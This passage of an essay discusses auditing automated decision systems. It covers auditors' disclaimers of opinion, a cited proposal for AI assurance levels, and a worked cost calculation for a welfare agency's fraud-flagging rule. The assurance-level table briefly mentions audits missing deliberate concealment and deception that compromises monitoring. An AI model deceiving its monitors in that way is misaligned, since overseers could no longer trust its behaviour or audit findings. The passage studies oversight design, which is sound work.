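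The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and personal data. A patient injured because a diagnostic tool missed her illness might be able to use it, but a person wrongly refused a loan or a benefit generally could not, because the Directive does not cover financial loss alone. The presumption would therefore not apply to most systems that score, sort and flag people unless they also caused damage that the Directive covers.

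### Auditors who decline to give an opinion

Financial auditors have a standard way to report that they don't know whether accounts are right, called a disclaimer of opinion. They use it when they can't get enough evidence and think the undetected errors could be serious and widespread. If they find that the accounts do contain such errors, they give an adverse opinion instead. The head of the UK's National Audit Office disclaimed an opinion on the government's consolidated accounts for 2022–23 because too many English councils had not supplied audited figures.

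An auditor of an automated decision system could use the same distinction, issuing an adverse opinion on a broken system such as OxRec and a disclaimer on an unverified one. Without the option of a disclaimer, an auditor who has seen little evidence may report only that she found no faults, and readers may take that as a pass. A disclaimer affects whether a system is used only if the regulator has attached a consequence to it. If the default is to allow use until someone shows a fault, the deployer can ignore the disclaimer and keep using the system.

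*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A higher level means that the auditor has better grounds for the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
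|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly sending the system queries | Differences between documents and actual practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some access to internals, internal records and staff | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
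| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, even if the company tries hard to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for such companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. A finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model.

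The levels concern safety and security at AI companies, so a welfare agency could not simply adopt them. The main evidence it lacks is usually a count of correct and incorrect flags, which it could collect without hardware checks. But reporting how much evidence supports a conclusion would be just as useful there. The risk is that providers will advertise a low level as a seal of approval. In the example of an AAL-1 conclusion, a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A buyer could easily read this as proof that the system can't. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such a limited engagement an audit.

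### What the missing evidence is worth

The welfare agency with the address rule can work out what it would gain from better evidence. Suppose that catching a fraudster gains the public £5,000, and that wrongly flagging someone costs £500, all of which falls on the claimant. In world A, 15% of flagged claimants are fraudsters, and in world B only 2% are. The average value of a flag is therefore:

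- World A: 0.15 × £5,000 − 0.85 × £500 = +£325
- World B: 0.02 × £5,000 − 0.98 × £500 = −£390

If the two worlds are equally likely, using the rule loses an average of £32.50 per flag, so the agency should not use it. If an official then reads a reasonable-looking explanation and raises their estimate of the probability of world A to 0.6, the average becomes a gain of £39 per flag (0.6 × £325 − 0.4 × £390), and using the rule looks worthwhile.

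The explanation was useful because it changed the decision and improved the expected result. But the official still has a 40% chance of being in world B. If she could learn which world she was in before deciding, she would use the rule only in world A, for an average of 0.6 × £325 = £195 per flag. That is £156 more than the £39 she expects from acting on the explanation alone.

It is fairer to value the explanation before she reads it. With the probabilities used earlier, it has a 75% chance of looking reasonable and leading her to use the rule. If it looks absurd, she won't use the rule and will neither gain nor lose. The explanation is worth 0.75 × £39, or about £29 per flag. Knowing which world she is in would be worth £162.50, so the explanation provides about 18% of that value.

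The agency can get most of the rest by checking 100 randomly chosen flagged claimants and continuing only if it finds at least 8 frauds. The table shows the expected result for all 1,000 flagged claimants, including the 100 in the trial, and accounts for the small chance that the trial leads to the wrong decision.

| Policy | World A | World B | Equal chances | After a reasonable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
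| Allow full use | +£325,000 | −£390,000 | −£32,500 | +£39,000 |
| Refuse use | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Check 100, then decide | +£321,000 | −£39,000 | +£141,000 | +£177,000 |

The trial is worth running even when the chances are equal and full use would lose money on average. It puts only 100 people at risk, and in world A the agency can then use the rule for the other 900. After the reasonable explanation, full use looks better than refusal, but the trial is still worth more than four times as much as full use. An agency that compared only full use and refusal would miss the best of the three options.

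On these figures, the trial is the better choice because the checks are quick and the two scenarios are very different. A lender might have to wait years to see who repaid, and would lose good business in the meantime if it held back a model that worked. The trial would also be worth less if the agency had only 150 people to flag, because few would be left to benefit from what it learned.

### When wrongful flags cost more

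The result after the explanation depends heavily on the £500 figure for the cost of a wrongful flag. If a wrongful flag costs more than about £543, full use loses money on average, even though the explanation looked reasonable. The cost can be far higher than that. Brian Russell, one of the people Michigan's MiDAS falsely accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and Raji and colleagues report that the state took two years to clear him.

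If a wrongful flag costs £600, the rule would still gain £240 per flag in world A and lose £488 in world B, so the agency should run the trial. Above about £882, the rule loses money even in world A. At £1,000, the agency shouldn't use the rule in either world, so more evidence about it would be worthless. The agency would do better to look for a more accurate rule or to make each flag less harmful.

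An agency that ignores the £500 cost to claimants will instead calculate that the rule gains £100 per flag in world B, simply because 2% of any group of claimants are fraudsters. This is a good reason not to let the deployer choose the default alone. Making it compensate people it wrongly flags would bring its calculation closer to the public's.

Some harms can't sensibly be weighed against benefits. Criminal courts require proof of each defendant's guilt, even when the expected benefit of convicting without it would exceed the expected harm. That is why it is so hard to defend a presumption that supplied part of the proof against subpostmasters. If the agency regards a false accusation of fraud in the same way, it can't justify 850 of them in world A by pointing to the 150 fraudsters it caught.

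The agency could still use the rule if a flag led only to a check of records it already held, and if no one lost a payment or faced an accusation until an official had found evidence about that person. The agency would then be limiting what the rule may do to people instead of deciding how bad each mistake is. It would still have to count how often officials found nothing, because in world B they would be searching 980 innocent people's records with no better reason than random selection would give.
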